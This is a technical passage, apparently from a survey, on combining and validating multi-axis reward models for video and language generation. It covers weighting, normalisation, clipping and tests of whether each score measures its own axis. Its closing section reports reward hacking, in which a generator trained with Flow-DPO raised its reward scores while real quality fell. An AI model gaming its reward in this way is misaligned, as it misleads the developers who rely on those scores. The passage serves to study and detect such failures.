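Per-axis filtering could also remove some of the conflicts that separate axes are meant to record. In VideoFeedback, visual quality and temporal consistency have a correlation of about 0.6, so a model can lower its loss by predicting similar scores for the two. Suppose a clip is sharp but its objects keep changing shape, and the annotator correctly gives it a 3 for visual quality and a 1 for temporal consistency. If the model follows the correlation and predicts 2.5 for temporal consistency, the error is 1.5, the same as for clip B's wrong text label, so the filter would treat both labels the same way.

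A wrong label is harder to catch when it follows the usual pattern. If a halo effect had led the annotator to give the same clip a 3 on both axes, the model's error on temporal consistency would be only 0.5, and the bad label would stay in the data.

Pruning 0.5% of clips per axis cannot remove many conflicting clips, but those it removes may be among the most informative. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged clips have conflicting labels. A developer could check whether conflicting labels are more common among the flagged clips than in the rest of the dataset, and have someone review the flagged conflicts by hand before removing them.

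## Combining the axis scores into one reward

A multi-axis reward model gives each clip several scores, but most methods for training a generator can use only one. Direct preference optimization needs a winner from each pair of clips. GRPO, which was used to train RubricRM, needs one reward for each output in a group. Training can only make an output more or less likely as a whole, so at some point the developer has to reduce that output's scores to one number.

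This step, scalarization, brings back the conflict that separate labels kept visible. Clip A of the running dog is sharper and clip B follows the prompt better, so any formula that ranks them has to decide how much each quality counts. The most common formula is a weighted sum:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x, y)$$

### Scores on different scales

Suppose a reward model for robot videos gives clip A 0.20 for physical realism and 3.0 for task completion, and gives clip B 0.10 and 3.2. If we add the raw scores, B wins by 3.30 to 3.20. But if the standard deviation across clips is 0.03 for physics scores and 1.0 for task scores, A leads by 3.3 standard deviations on physics and trails by 0.2 standard deviations on the task. Dividing each score by its axis's standard deviation before adding them makes A win clearly.

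An axis's influence on the combined reward is therefore roughly its weight times the spread of its scores. With equal weights, the task score in this example has about 33 times the influence of the physics score. Bradley-Terry scores are especially prone to this problem because they are not tied to the rating scale. When annotators agree about an axis, training pushes its scores further apart, so a raw sum can favour whichever axis was easiest to judge. Peng and colleagues added a loss on the combined score partly to bring the axes onto a common scale.

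### Fixed weights

The simplest approach is to choose the weights by hand. Liu and colleagues averaged VideoReward's three scores equally, used the average to pick the winner of each training pair, and trained a video generator on the labelled pairs. They also tried a method that lets the weights change without retraining. A small reward model scores the unfinished video at each generation step, and the gradient of the weighted sum of its scores steers the video towards a higher reward.

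The table shows how often the steered video beat the original generator's video on each axis, in per cent. A figure of 50 means no change.

| Weights | Text alignment | Motion quality | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 70.42 | 46.48 | 60.56 |
| Text 0.8, motion 0.1, visual 0.1 | 60.86 | 63.73 | 66.50 |
| Text 0.6, motion 0.1, visual 0.1 | 53.28 | 67.59 | 68.94 |
| Motion 0.5, visual 0.5 | 26.65 | 93.23 | 86.43 |

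Steering for text alignment alone improved it but slightly worsened motion quality. Steering for visual and motion quality produced very high win rates on both, but text alignment got worse for almost three-quarters of the prompts. Even weights of 0.1 each on visual and motion quality raised the motion win rate by 17 points and lowered the text alignment win rate by almost 10.

VideoReward scored these results. The steering used a separate model, but that model was also trained on preference pairs, so the two may share some biases. VideoReward's scores can also disagree with other measures of quality. On VBench's prompts, VideoReward scored the trained generator's visual quality above the original's 93.42% of the time, while VBench's own quality score fell slightly, from 84.37 to 84.19.

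The trade-off also depends on the training method, because a generator can raise the same weighted total in different ways. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of the generator with the same equal weights. The first kept a constant penalty for moving away from the original generator, and the second relaxed the penalty at the noisiest generation steps. On a second set of prompts, the first version's win rate on text alignment was 68.26%, compared with 28.14% for the second, but the second did better on motion (91.23% against 81.01%).

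A weighted sum can also fail to select a good compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose three clips score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two axes. If the weights add up to one, the better of the first two clips always gets at least 0.5 and the balanced clip always gets 0.4, so the balanced clip never wins, even if most viewers would prefer a clip that is acceptable in both respects. Ranking clips by their lowest score would select the balanced clip, but it ignores any improvement on the higher-scoring axis.

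### Weights fitted to overall preferences

A developer can estimate the weights from people's overall choices instead of guessing them. VisionReward does this with the yes/no questions described earlier, and its reward is the sum of the weights of all the questions answered "yes". To find the weights for video, Xu and colleagues took 1,795 pairs of videos with a human preference and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the preferred video from the differences between the two videos' answers.

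Because many answers overlap, some weights came out negative, which would mean penalising a video for a good answer. Xu and colleagues set these weights to zero after each pass through the data and continued fitting. These are some of the final weights:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Does the video avoid failing the prompt completely? | 1.142 |
| Does it meet all the prompt's requirements? | 0.954 |
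| Is the object's movement completely realistic? | 0.439 |
| Are the details very refined? | 0.429 |
| Is the image quality very stable? | 0.269 |
| Is the camera motion highly dynamic? | 0.112 |
| Four questions on the amount of object movement | 0 each |
| Four questions on safety | 0 each |

The weights make the trade-off easy to inspect. Suppose clip B flickers and loses the points for realistic movement and stable quality, 0.708 in total, but gains 0.954 because only it meets all the prompt's requirements. If both clips get the same answers to the other questions, B wins. If the prompt had asked only for "a dog on a beach", both clips would meet it and the nearly still clip A would win. Object movement therefore earns points only when the prompt asks for it.

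A fitted weight depends on the videos in the dataset as well as on people's values. The pairs came from three older generators, whose livelier videos may often have been more distorted. With a better generator, people might value movement more, but the weights would stay the same until someone refitted them. The safety questions got weights of zero, and in the test videos their answers had no correlation with preference, probably because almost every video was safe. A regression can't estimate the importance of something that hardly varies, so a generator trained on this reward would lose no points on the safety questions for producing harmful content. A developer would have to set those weights by hand.

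### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed and fitted weights are the same for every prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presented an early alternative for language models. Its model, ArmoRM, scores a response on 19 axes, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. A small gating network then uses the prompt to compute a non-negative weight for each axis, with the weights adding up to one. It can put most of the weight on safety for a prompt that could lead to a dangerous answer, and on correctness for a maths question.

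Training has two stages. A linear layer on top of a frozen eight-billion-parameter backbone first learns the axis scores from ratings. The gating network then learns from overall preferences with a Bradley-Terry loss, while the axis scores stay fixed. Keeping them fixed avoids the problem described earlier, in which an overall label pushes every axis score to favour the winner.

Most of the axis scores rose with the length of the response, and no set of non-negative weights could remove that bias. ArmoRM therefore subtracts part of the verbosity score from each of the others:

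$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The factor $\lambda_i$ makes the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. With Pearson correlation, it equals the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of verbosity. If helpfulness and verbosity have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.6, then $\lambda_i = 0.6$, and a response that is one point more verbose must be 0.6 points more helpful to get the same corrected score. ArmoRM applied the same principle with rank correlation. The correction also penalises answers that are long because they are thorough. A video developer could similarly subtract the part of a visual-quality score that stillness predicts, at the risk of penalising good videos of calm scenes.

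ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the Bradley-Terry model used as its backbone scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions and reasoning, and accuracy on easy chat questions fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gating network, because ArmoRM also used the axis ratings and the verbosity correction.

Prompt-dependent weights would suit video, where Oshima and colleagues found that movement mattered more for action-heavy prompts. But because these weights are the same for every output of a given prompt, they cannot express a rule like the one in ImageReward's guidelines, where the balance between fidelity and text alignment depended on how much the images differed.

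### Keeping only pairs with a winner on every axis

Another option is to avoid the trade-off. Xu and colleagues trained generators with DPO on pairs in which the winner scored at least as high as the loser on all of VisionReward's broad dimensions. Picking the winner then requires no weights between dimensions, although the weights within each dimension still matter.

They compared this filter with ordinary selection by total score, using about 5,000 pairs each to train the video generator CogVideoX-5B. About 28% of the pairs chosen by total score had a winner that lost on at least one dimension. VisionReward scored the results:

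| Dimension | Original generator | Pairs chosen by total | Pairs with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alignment | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
| Visual quality | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Dynamic | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Preservation of shape | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.721 |
| **Overall** | **4.303** | **4.515** | **4.573** |

The filter prevented the loss of text alignment and reduced the loss of movement, but it also made the gain in shape preservation smaller. The dynamic score still fell, even though no winner in the filtered pairs had a lower dynamic score than its loser. Many pairs were probably tied on that dimension, and learning to preserve shapes may also make a generator produce less movement.

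The protection also covers only camera motion, because the published weights for the dynamic score are zero on all four questions about object movement. A pair in which a video of a motionless dog beats one of a running dog can still pass the filter.

Filtering also discards data. For images, Xu and colleagues generated eight pictures for each of about 63,000 prompts, and about 43% of the possible pairs passed the filter. Stricter filters did slightly worse. Requiring the winner to be at least as good on every sub-dimension gave an overall score of 4.539, and requiring it on every question gave 4.514. Jang and colleagues' results on conflict-free pairs also suggest that a filter can work well when there are plenty of pairs. But filtering doesn't teach the generator which quality to give up when it cannot have both, and GRPO still requires a reward for every output in a group, including those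 with mixed results.

### Normalising before or after the sum

GRPO already rescales the rewards within each group to get the advantage. With several axes, a developer can do this after adding the scores or before:

$$A_i^{\text{after}} = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}, \qquad A_i^{\text{before}} = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{ik} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is output $i$'s score on axis $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that axis's mean and standard deviation within the group. The table compares the two for four clips, with a weight of 0.5 on each axis.

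| Clip | Visual score | Text score | Advantage, normalising after | Advantage, normalising before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | -0.95 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | -1.05 | -1 |

If the scores are normalised only after they are summed, the text score dominates because it has 20 times the spread. Training then encourages clip 2 almost as strongly as clip 1, even though clip 2 has a worse picture. Normalising each axis first gives the two conflicting clips an advantage of zero, so training concentrates on the clips that are better or worse on both axes. The weights $w_k$ then roughly reflect how much each axis influences the reward.

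GDPO, a method for training language models on several rewards, introduced this kind of separate normalisation in 2026. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) adapted it in October to rubric rewards, in which a language-model judge checks a response against a list of criteria. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Xia and colleagues grouped the criteria for chat responses into five axes, such as factual reliability and communication style. As training raised the total reward, conciseness scores steadily fell. Few criteria covered it, so a response could gain more by adding material that met other criteria.

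Their remedy normalises the scores on each axis within a group of eight responses, then averages them with equal weight. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, averaged over the last third of training. The model scored 61.75 before training.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Weighted share of all criteria | 67.41 |
| Equal average of the axes, without normalising | 64.76 |
| Equal average of the axes, normalised first | 72.46 |

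Giving the axes equal weights without normalising made the result worse than leaving them alone, partly because scores vary more on axes with fewer criteria. If a response meets each criterion half the time, an axis with one criterion scores either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten independent criteria, the standard deviation falls to 0.16. Equal weights therefore give the one-criterion axis about three times the influence of the ten-criterion axis.

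The normalised version also produced responses that were 13% shorter at the end of training, although its total rubric score rose about as fast. On medical questions, where the criteria were already spread more evenly across axes, the gain was only 1.9 points.

#### Axes that overlap

Normalising each axis separately gives the axes equal spread, but they can still measure the same thing. If two of three axes are nearly identical, an equal sum counts their shared quality twice. When Xia and colleagues added an overall preference score to the rubric, they used regression to remove the part that the rubric axes already explained and kept only the remainder. This raised the win rate to 79.58, compared with 78.13 when they added the normalised preference score directly and 77.08 when they used the preference score alone.

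#### Axes that nobody named

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) also normalised the scores on each axis before combining them, but their reward model learned its three axes from overall preferences. No labels defined the axes, though they roughly corresponded to contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity. The weights for combining the scores depended on the prompt.

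The trained language model had a win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Using one mean and standard deviation for all the axes lowered this by about 4 points and lengthened the average answer from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens. The method seems to have kept a length-related axis from dominating the combined reward.

Normalising the scores can't rule out every bad trade-off. In a group of eight, a normalised score cannot exceed about 2.6, however extreme the original score was, but a large enough gain on one axis can still outweigh small losses on the others. Umer and colleagues therefore monitored each axis's share of the variation in the original scores. If one axis's share grew too much, they reduced its weight and kept the language model closer to its starting point. This correction added 3.67 points by the third pass through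 the training data and 8.65 by the fifth.

### When equalising the axes makes the ranking worse

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) complicates the case for rescaling. The paper studies judges that give each criterion a continuous score, the log-odds of answering "yes". It defines a criterion's gain as its average score for responses that meet it minus its average score for those that don't. Under equal weights, a criterion with a gain of 20 counts ten times as much as one with a gain of 2.

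They used the true labels to remove this imbalance, shifting and scaling each criterion's scores so that they averaged 0 for responses that failed the criterion and 1 for responses that met it. The share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly then fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain gives more weight to noise from criteria with small gains. Suppose two criteria have gains of 20 and 2, and both have random errors with a standard deviation of 4. After division, the standard deviations are 0.2 and 2, so the second, less reliable criterion adds ten times as much noise as the first. A small gain often means that the judge's scores barely distinguish responses that meet the criterion from those that don't, and rescaling amplifies these near-random scores.

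Xia and colleagues divided by the spread of the scores rather than by the gain, so their results do not directly contradict this. The spread includes the noise, so dividing by it amplifies the noise less. If half the responses meet each criterion, dividing by the spread turns the two errors into 0.37 and 0.97. But the less reliable criterion still gets more influence than it had in the raw sum, so normalising can make the combined reward worse if an axis has a small spread because the reward model is bad at scoring it.

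Fan and colleagues proposed limiting extreme scores instead. Their method sorts the scores in a group into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the medians to the nearer median. A criterion can then contribute no more than the distance between the medians, while scores in between keep their differences. The share of perfectly ranked groups rose to 77.22%.

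They also used the rewards to train a language model with GRPO. Its WritingBench score, averaged over three training runs, rose from 43.32 to 45.83 with the raw scores and to 52.24 with the clipped ones. They did not include separate normalisation in this comparison. Clipping also assumes that the criteria share a scale, as log-odds from one judge do. In the robot example, the low median would probably fall among the physics scores and the high one among the task scores, so clipping alone would not put the axes on a common scale.

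### Combining rewards in a working video system

Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a 13.6-billion-parameter video generator trained with GRPO on separate rewards for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. The visual reward comes from HPSv3, an image preference model that scores individual frames. The motion and text rewards come from two models based on Liu and colleagues' work, which Meituan fine-tuned on its own labels. The motion model receives only greyscale videos because its scores had favoured certain colours.

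Meituan's LongCat-Video normalises each reward before adding them up, but to avoid amplifying noise, it divides by the largest standard deviation that any prompt in the batch has on that axis, not by each prompt's own. If all the clips for a prompt are about equally sharp, the small differences in their visual scores may be mostly error, and dividing by their own standard deviation would scale them up to match the large differences in other prompts. If one prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the most varied prompt's scores have one of 0.10, the first prompt's advantages are a tenth of what ordinary normalisation would give.

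When Meituan trained with HPSv3 alone, the generator drifted towards still videos, as you would expect from a reward that scores one frame at a time. Adding the motion reward counteracted this, while HPSv3 continued to improve picture quality. The report shows example frames and all the rewards rising together during training, but gives no measurements of movement with and without the motion reward. If the motion model's labels favoured stability over movement, as a single label for motion quality easily can, the motion reward would make the drift worse.

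Researchers still choose the weights largely by trial and error. In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026) combined rewards for video aesthetics, image aesthetics, motion and text alignment, which had different scales. They report that too much weight on text alignment could make videos look less natural, and that too much on motion or aesthetics could weaken the match with the prompt. They tuned the weights so that no single reward dominated, aiming mainly for the best visual quality.

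## Testing whether each score measures its own axis

A reward model can have good accuracy on every axis without scoring the axes separately. When two axes favour the same output, the model can get both right by using one general score for both. This fails only on pairs where the axes disagree about which output is better.

Suppose that visual quality and text alignment favour the same clip in 80% of pairs. One model has a perfect visual score and uses a copy of it as its text score. It is right on visual quality every time and on text alignment 80% of the time, for an average of 90%, but its text score is wrong on every conflicting pair. Another model scores each axis separately. Each score is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. This model gets both axes right on about 72% of the conflicting pairs, but its average is 85%, so a developer who compared only the averages would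 wrongly choose the first model.

### Accuracy on each axis

The simplest test compares each score with human labels for its own axis, first without tied pairs and then with them. Without ties, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. With ties, the score also has to be more accurate than calling every pair a tie. Each score should also predict the labels for its own axis better than the model's other scores do. For example, the text score should not predict the visual-quality labels better than the visual score does.

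Liu and colleagues compared four video reward models in this way. The table shows their accuracy without ties, in per cent. LiFT writes out its scores and reasons.

| Model | GenAI-Bench, overall | VideoGen-RewardBench, overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.69 | 50.22 | 47.72 | 51.09 | 50.34 |
| LiFT | 58.39 | 57.26 | 55.97 | 54.91 | 55.43 |
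| VisionReward | 72.41 | 67.59 | 59.03 | 60.98 | 61.15 |
| VideoReward | 72.89 | 73.59 | 75.66 | 74.70 | 72.20 |

(The last three columns are also from VideoGen-RewardBench.)

VideoScore does well on GenAI-Bench, where most clips, like those in its training data, last about two seconds and come from older generators. It does no better than guessing on VideoGen-RewardBench, which has longer clips from newer generators. The size of the drop depends on the set-up. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.1% and 57.4% for two versions of VideoScore on VideoGen-RewardBench, and 73.2% for VideoReward.

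Liu and colleagues used one combined score each from VideoScore and VisionReward for all three axes, so the columns for the separate axes don't show how well either model can score those axes separately. VisionReward's results of 59% to 61% show how well a general score does on each axis. Liu and colleagues did not test VideoScore's five separate scores.

Including ties makes the test harder. VisionReward's accuracy is then 47.43% on visual quality and 59.03% on motion quality, almost the same as that of random scores (47.42% and 59.07%). VideoReward reaches 59.68% and 66.03%.

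Newer results show how uneven the axes can be. *RewardVerse* reports that VideoScore2 picked the right clip in 63.0% of untied pairs on visual quality but only 49.7% on text alignment. Li, He and colleagues measured 67.7% for the same model on overall preference, which would give no hint of the weak text score. (VideoScore2 did better on text in their own benchmark, so the set-up may explain part of the weakness.)

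A reward model can do well on an axis it wasn't designed to measure. *RewardVerse* also compares reward models with human ratings on EvalVerse, a benchmark for cinematic video. Q-Scorer, which rates image quality, had a correlation of 0.517 with human ratings of visual quality and 0.593 with ratings of editing, or how logically the shots follow one another. Its correlation for editing was the highest of any existing model in the comparison, although image quality has little to do with editing. Q-Scorer's rank correlation for editing was only 0.337, however. The researchers suggest that some of these axes are partly correlated with basic image quality.

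### Recognising the generator

Most benchmarks pair clips from different generators, which makes another shortcut possible. Li, He and colleagues predicted people's choices from the generators' names alone, picking the generator that had won more often against the other in the rest of the data. This method was right for 77.4% of the untied pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench and 74.1% in GenAI-Bench, more than VideoReward on both.

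The comparison is not entirely fair to VideoReward, because the name-based method learned from the benchmark's own labels. But it shows that a model could score well by recognising each generator's typical look. If better generators tend to win on every axis, this shortcut would work for all the axis scores.

VideoReward may rely on this to some extent. On VBench-2.0, it favoured the two generators from its training data more than people did, and the two unfamiliar ones less. Sora, one of the unfamiliar generators, won 61.9% of its comparisons when people judged them but only 47.9% when VideoReward did. With only four generators, though, this pattern would appear by chance one time in eight. A simple precaution is to include test pairs in which both clips come from the same generator.

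### Accuracy on conflicting pairs

The next test uses only the conflicting pairs and counts how often the model gets both axes right. A model that copies one axis's score to the other gets 0%, and guessing each axis independently at random gets 25% on average. If a model's errors on the two axes are unrelated, the result should be close to the product of its two accuracies.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this purpose, but it uses written answers about images instead of videos. Annotators compared two answers on one criterion at a time, such as completeness or factual accuracy. For open-ended questions, they preferred different answers on different criteria for 206 of 299 prompts, partly because the researchers deliberately kept such cases. The table gives results for these questions, in per cent. The third column is only a rough estimate, calculated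 by squaring the average accuracy.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Both right, if errors were unrelated | Both right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4 | 29.6 | 17.3 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2 | 30.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 48.4 | 44.9 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 48.5 | 43.1 |

UnifiedReward-7B, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has slightly higher average accuracy than the original model but resolves half as many conflicts, far fewer than random guessing would. On 83.5% of the prompts where people's preferences were split, it picked the same winner on every criterion. Each criterion had its own query, so earlier answers could not have influenced later ones.

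Xiong and colleagues attribute such results to training on overall preferences, which fits the earlier argument that an overall label pushes every axis towards the same winner. But R1-Reward, another judge built on the same model, resolved slightly more conflicts than the original (20.4%).

### Correlation between the scores

A developer can also compare the correlation between two predicted scores with the correlation between the human labels for the same outputs. In VideoFeedback, the human labels for visual quality and temporal consistency correlate at about 0.6. If a model's scores for them correlated at 0.9, both scores would probably reflect the same general impression.

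A lower correlation between scores is not necessarily better. In an experiment in *WorldReasonBench* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored videos for reasoning, temporal consistency and aesthetics. When one prompt asked for all three scores, the correlation between reasoning and temporal consistency was 0.770. Asking for each score separately lowered this to 0.384, but the scores from the single prompt agreed better with people's preferences. The paper concludes that people's own scores are probably correlated, since a video that fails on reasoning often gets lower marks for the other qualities too.

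Noise can also lower a correlation. Adding enough random error to double the variance of both scores would reduce a correlation of 0.770 to 0.385 without making either score more specific to its axis, so this test needs to accompany the accuracy tests. The human correlation may also be too high because of a halo effect. If so, a model that matches it has learned the halo effect too. Having different annotators label each axis would provide a better reference.

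### The same video with another prompt

To test for context leakage, a developer can score the same video with its own prompt and with several unrelated ones. The text-alignment score should fall when the prompt is wrong, while the visual-quality and motion-quality scores should stay the same. VideoReward's visual and motion scores pass this test automatically because the model computes them before it processes the prompt. For other models, the test prompts should not specify a look, such as a dreamlike haze, that could reasonably change the standard for visual quality.

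To judge the size of any change, the developer needs to compare it with how much the score normally varies between videos. *RewardVerse* does this in a related test, which rewords the scoring instructions instead of swapping the prompt. After training, scores for the same video varied slightly more between wordings (a standard deviation of 0.113, up from 0.094). But scores also varied much more between videos, so the effect of wording fell from 20.6% of the overall spread to 8.5%.

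A text score must also depend on the prompt. Li, He and colleagues checked this with TempCompass, a benchmark that offers two captions for each video. VideoReward gave the correct caption the higher score 69.5% of the time, while the original VideoScore did so 40.1% of the time, counting ties as wrong.

### Edits that change one axis

The most direct test changes one quality of a clip and keeps the others as constant as possible. The score for that axis should fall and the rest should barely move. Li, He and colleagues made 8,000 such pairs with eight kinds of edit. For example, they

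- cut a clip into six segments and shuffled them
- repeated some frames so that the movement stuttered
- regenerated the movement between fixed frames
- changed one detail of the prompt, generated a new clip from it, and scored that clip against the original prompt
- generated the clip in 8 steps instead of 50, which lowers visual quality.

The researchers also replaced some clips with ones from weaker generators, which can affect every axis. The table shows the percentage of times each model preferred the original clip. For models with several scores, they used the score that matched the edit.

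| | Shuffled segments | Stutter | New movement | Changed detail | Fewer steps | Weaker generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8 | 71.6 | 84.7 | 74.1 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 52.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 71.7 | 76.8 | 86.7 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 54.2 | 34.9 | 64.7 | 60.1 | 70.2 | 82.4 |
| PickScore | 45.0 | 54.2 | 68.3 | 78.0 | 68.0 | 89.6 |
| People | 100 | 93 | 100 | 98 | 84 | 98 |

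PickScore rates individual frames, so its scores cannot reflect their order, yet it is the best of these models at identifying the weaker generator. Nine reward models ranked in exactly the same order on GenAI-Bench as on the weaker-generator pairs in the table. None of the five published benchmarks the researchers checked reliably predicted which models would detect shuffled segments.

Giving VideoReward more frames raised its accuracy on shuffled clips to 66.1%. Training it on similar edits raised that accuracy to 89.5% on new prompts. This training also raised VideoReward's agreement with people on VBench-2.0 from 56.3% to 63.5%, although its accuracy on GenAI-Bench fell from 69.9% to 68.2%.

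These results show whether the right score fell, but a full test would also check that the other scores stayed about the same. The same clips could be used for both checks. For instance, shuffling the frames leaves each one intact, so a large drop in the visual-quality score would suggest that it also measures motion.

People do not fully separate the two either. When raters compared the visual quality of whole clips, they preferred the original to the version with new movement in 17 of the 20 pairs where they named a winner. When they compared single frames, they judged 41 of 45 pairs equal. A model trained on labels for whole clips could learn the same bias.

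Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied a similar idea to language models in *RM-Bench*. They produced correct and subtly wrong answers, each in a short and a long version, and plotted the correctness and verbosity scores that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave them. The correctness score should depend only on whether the answer contains the error, and the verbosity score only on its length. The correctness score separated correct answers from wrong ones on safety questions, but the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

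That overlap may just mean that the model was bad at spotting errors. Its accuracy across all subjects is clearer evidence that style affected its judgement. The model picked the correct answer 81.0% of the time when that answer had the more detailed style, but only 56.1% of the time when the wrong answer did.

### Looking inside the features

If a score fails these tests, the backbone may lack the necessary information, or the head may be using it badly. One way to find out which is to freeze the backbone and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels for one axis from the backbone's features.

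*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used probes to build MRMBench, which covers six axes for language models: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. No reward model ranked near the top on all six. In the main results on the easier version of the benchmark, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average, 79.6%, and scored 90.9% on harmlessness. But it scored only 69.9% on coherence, while Eurus-RM-7B scored 72.7%.

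Some of these figures may be weak evidence about the features. Five of the 16 models in the main results scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their probes gave the most common answer every time. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model's own score measures only its intended axis. For example, a visual-quality head can still mix in text alignment even when the features contain a good measure of sharpness.

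Huo and colleagues also used ten reward models to train language models. On each axis, the probe's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the trained model's win rate. However, the reward models differed mainly in size and amount of training data, which probably affected all the axes together. The correlations therefore don't show that a better probe result on one axis leads to improvement on that axis in particular.

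### Warning signs during generator training

A reward model that passes every test on ordinary outputs can still fail once a generator starts to optimise its scores. The typical warning sign is one score that keeps rising while human ratings or quality on another axis get worse.

This happened with one of the two generators that Liu and colleagues trained on the equal average of VideoReward's scores, using a method called Flow-DPO. The penalty that kept it close to the original generator depended on the noise level $t$, which runs from 0 for a clean video to 1 for pure noise:

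$$\beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$$

At $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 1% of its full strength, so the generator can change a lot at the noisiest steps. Its win rates according to VideoReward were 91.23% on motion quality and 88.44% on visual quality, but only 28.14% on text alignment.

The text score registered the fall in text alignment, so the fall is not a failure of that score. Large gains on the other two axes could outweigh this loss in an average, so the developer might have missed it with only a single overall score.

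The visual and motion scores are more suspect. VBench's separate quality score fell from 84.37 to 81.52 even as VideoReward's scores showed large improvements, and Liu and colleagues observed visual artefacts. They describe this as reward hacking, meaning the generator raised its scores without getting better. VideoReward had also labelled the training pairs, so its win rates could not show whether the generator had really improved. Keeping the penalty constant, as was done for the other generator, largely avoided the problem.

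Milder versions of the same pattern appear elsewhere. In *RewardVerse*, training the generator Wan-2.2 on VideoReward's visual-quality score raised the model's VBench score for imaging quality from 0.640 to 0.648 but lowered its text score from 0.428 to 0.392. When Li, He and colleagues trained a smaller Wan-2.2 model with VideoReward, its average on VBench-2.0 rose from 47.3 to 49.0, but its camera-motion score fell from 15.7 to 7.4.

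Developers can catch such problems earlier by plotting each axis's score separately during training, alongside a metric that the generator is not trained on. That metric can also be wrong, so people should regularly compare new outputs with the original generator's, one axis at a time.

### From symptom to check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Two scores nearly always pick the same winner | The model learned a general impression, perhaps from labels with a halo effect | Measure accuracy on conflicting pairs, using different annotators for each axis |
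| The visual score changes with the prompt | Context leakage | Score the same video with several prompts |
| Accuracy is good without ties but poor with them | The model exaggerates small differences | Look at the score gaps on pairs that people called ties |
| Accuracy is good on benchmarks but poor on edited clips | The model recognises generators or judges single frames | Use edits that change one axis, with the same generator for both clips |
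| Accuracy drops on newer videos | The training data are out of date | Test on generators that were not in the training data |
| An axis scores worse than it does in a model of its own | Interference in the shared network | Train both models on the same labels and compare them over several runs |
| One axis stays weak while the average looks fine | Wrong labels on that axis, which a total can hide, as Wang and colleagues found | Have people relabel both the suspicious clips and a random sample |
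| One score climbs while another falls | The combined reward favours the first axis | Change the weights and repeat a short training run |
| A score climbs while people see no improvement | Reward hacking | Have people compare outputs on that axis without knowing which generator made them |
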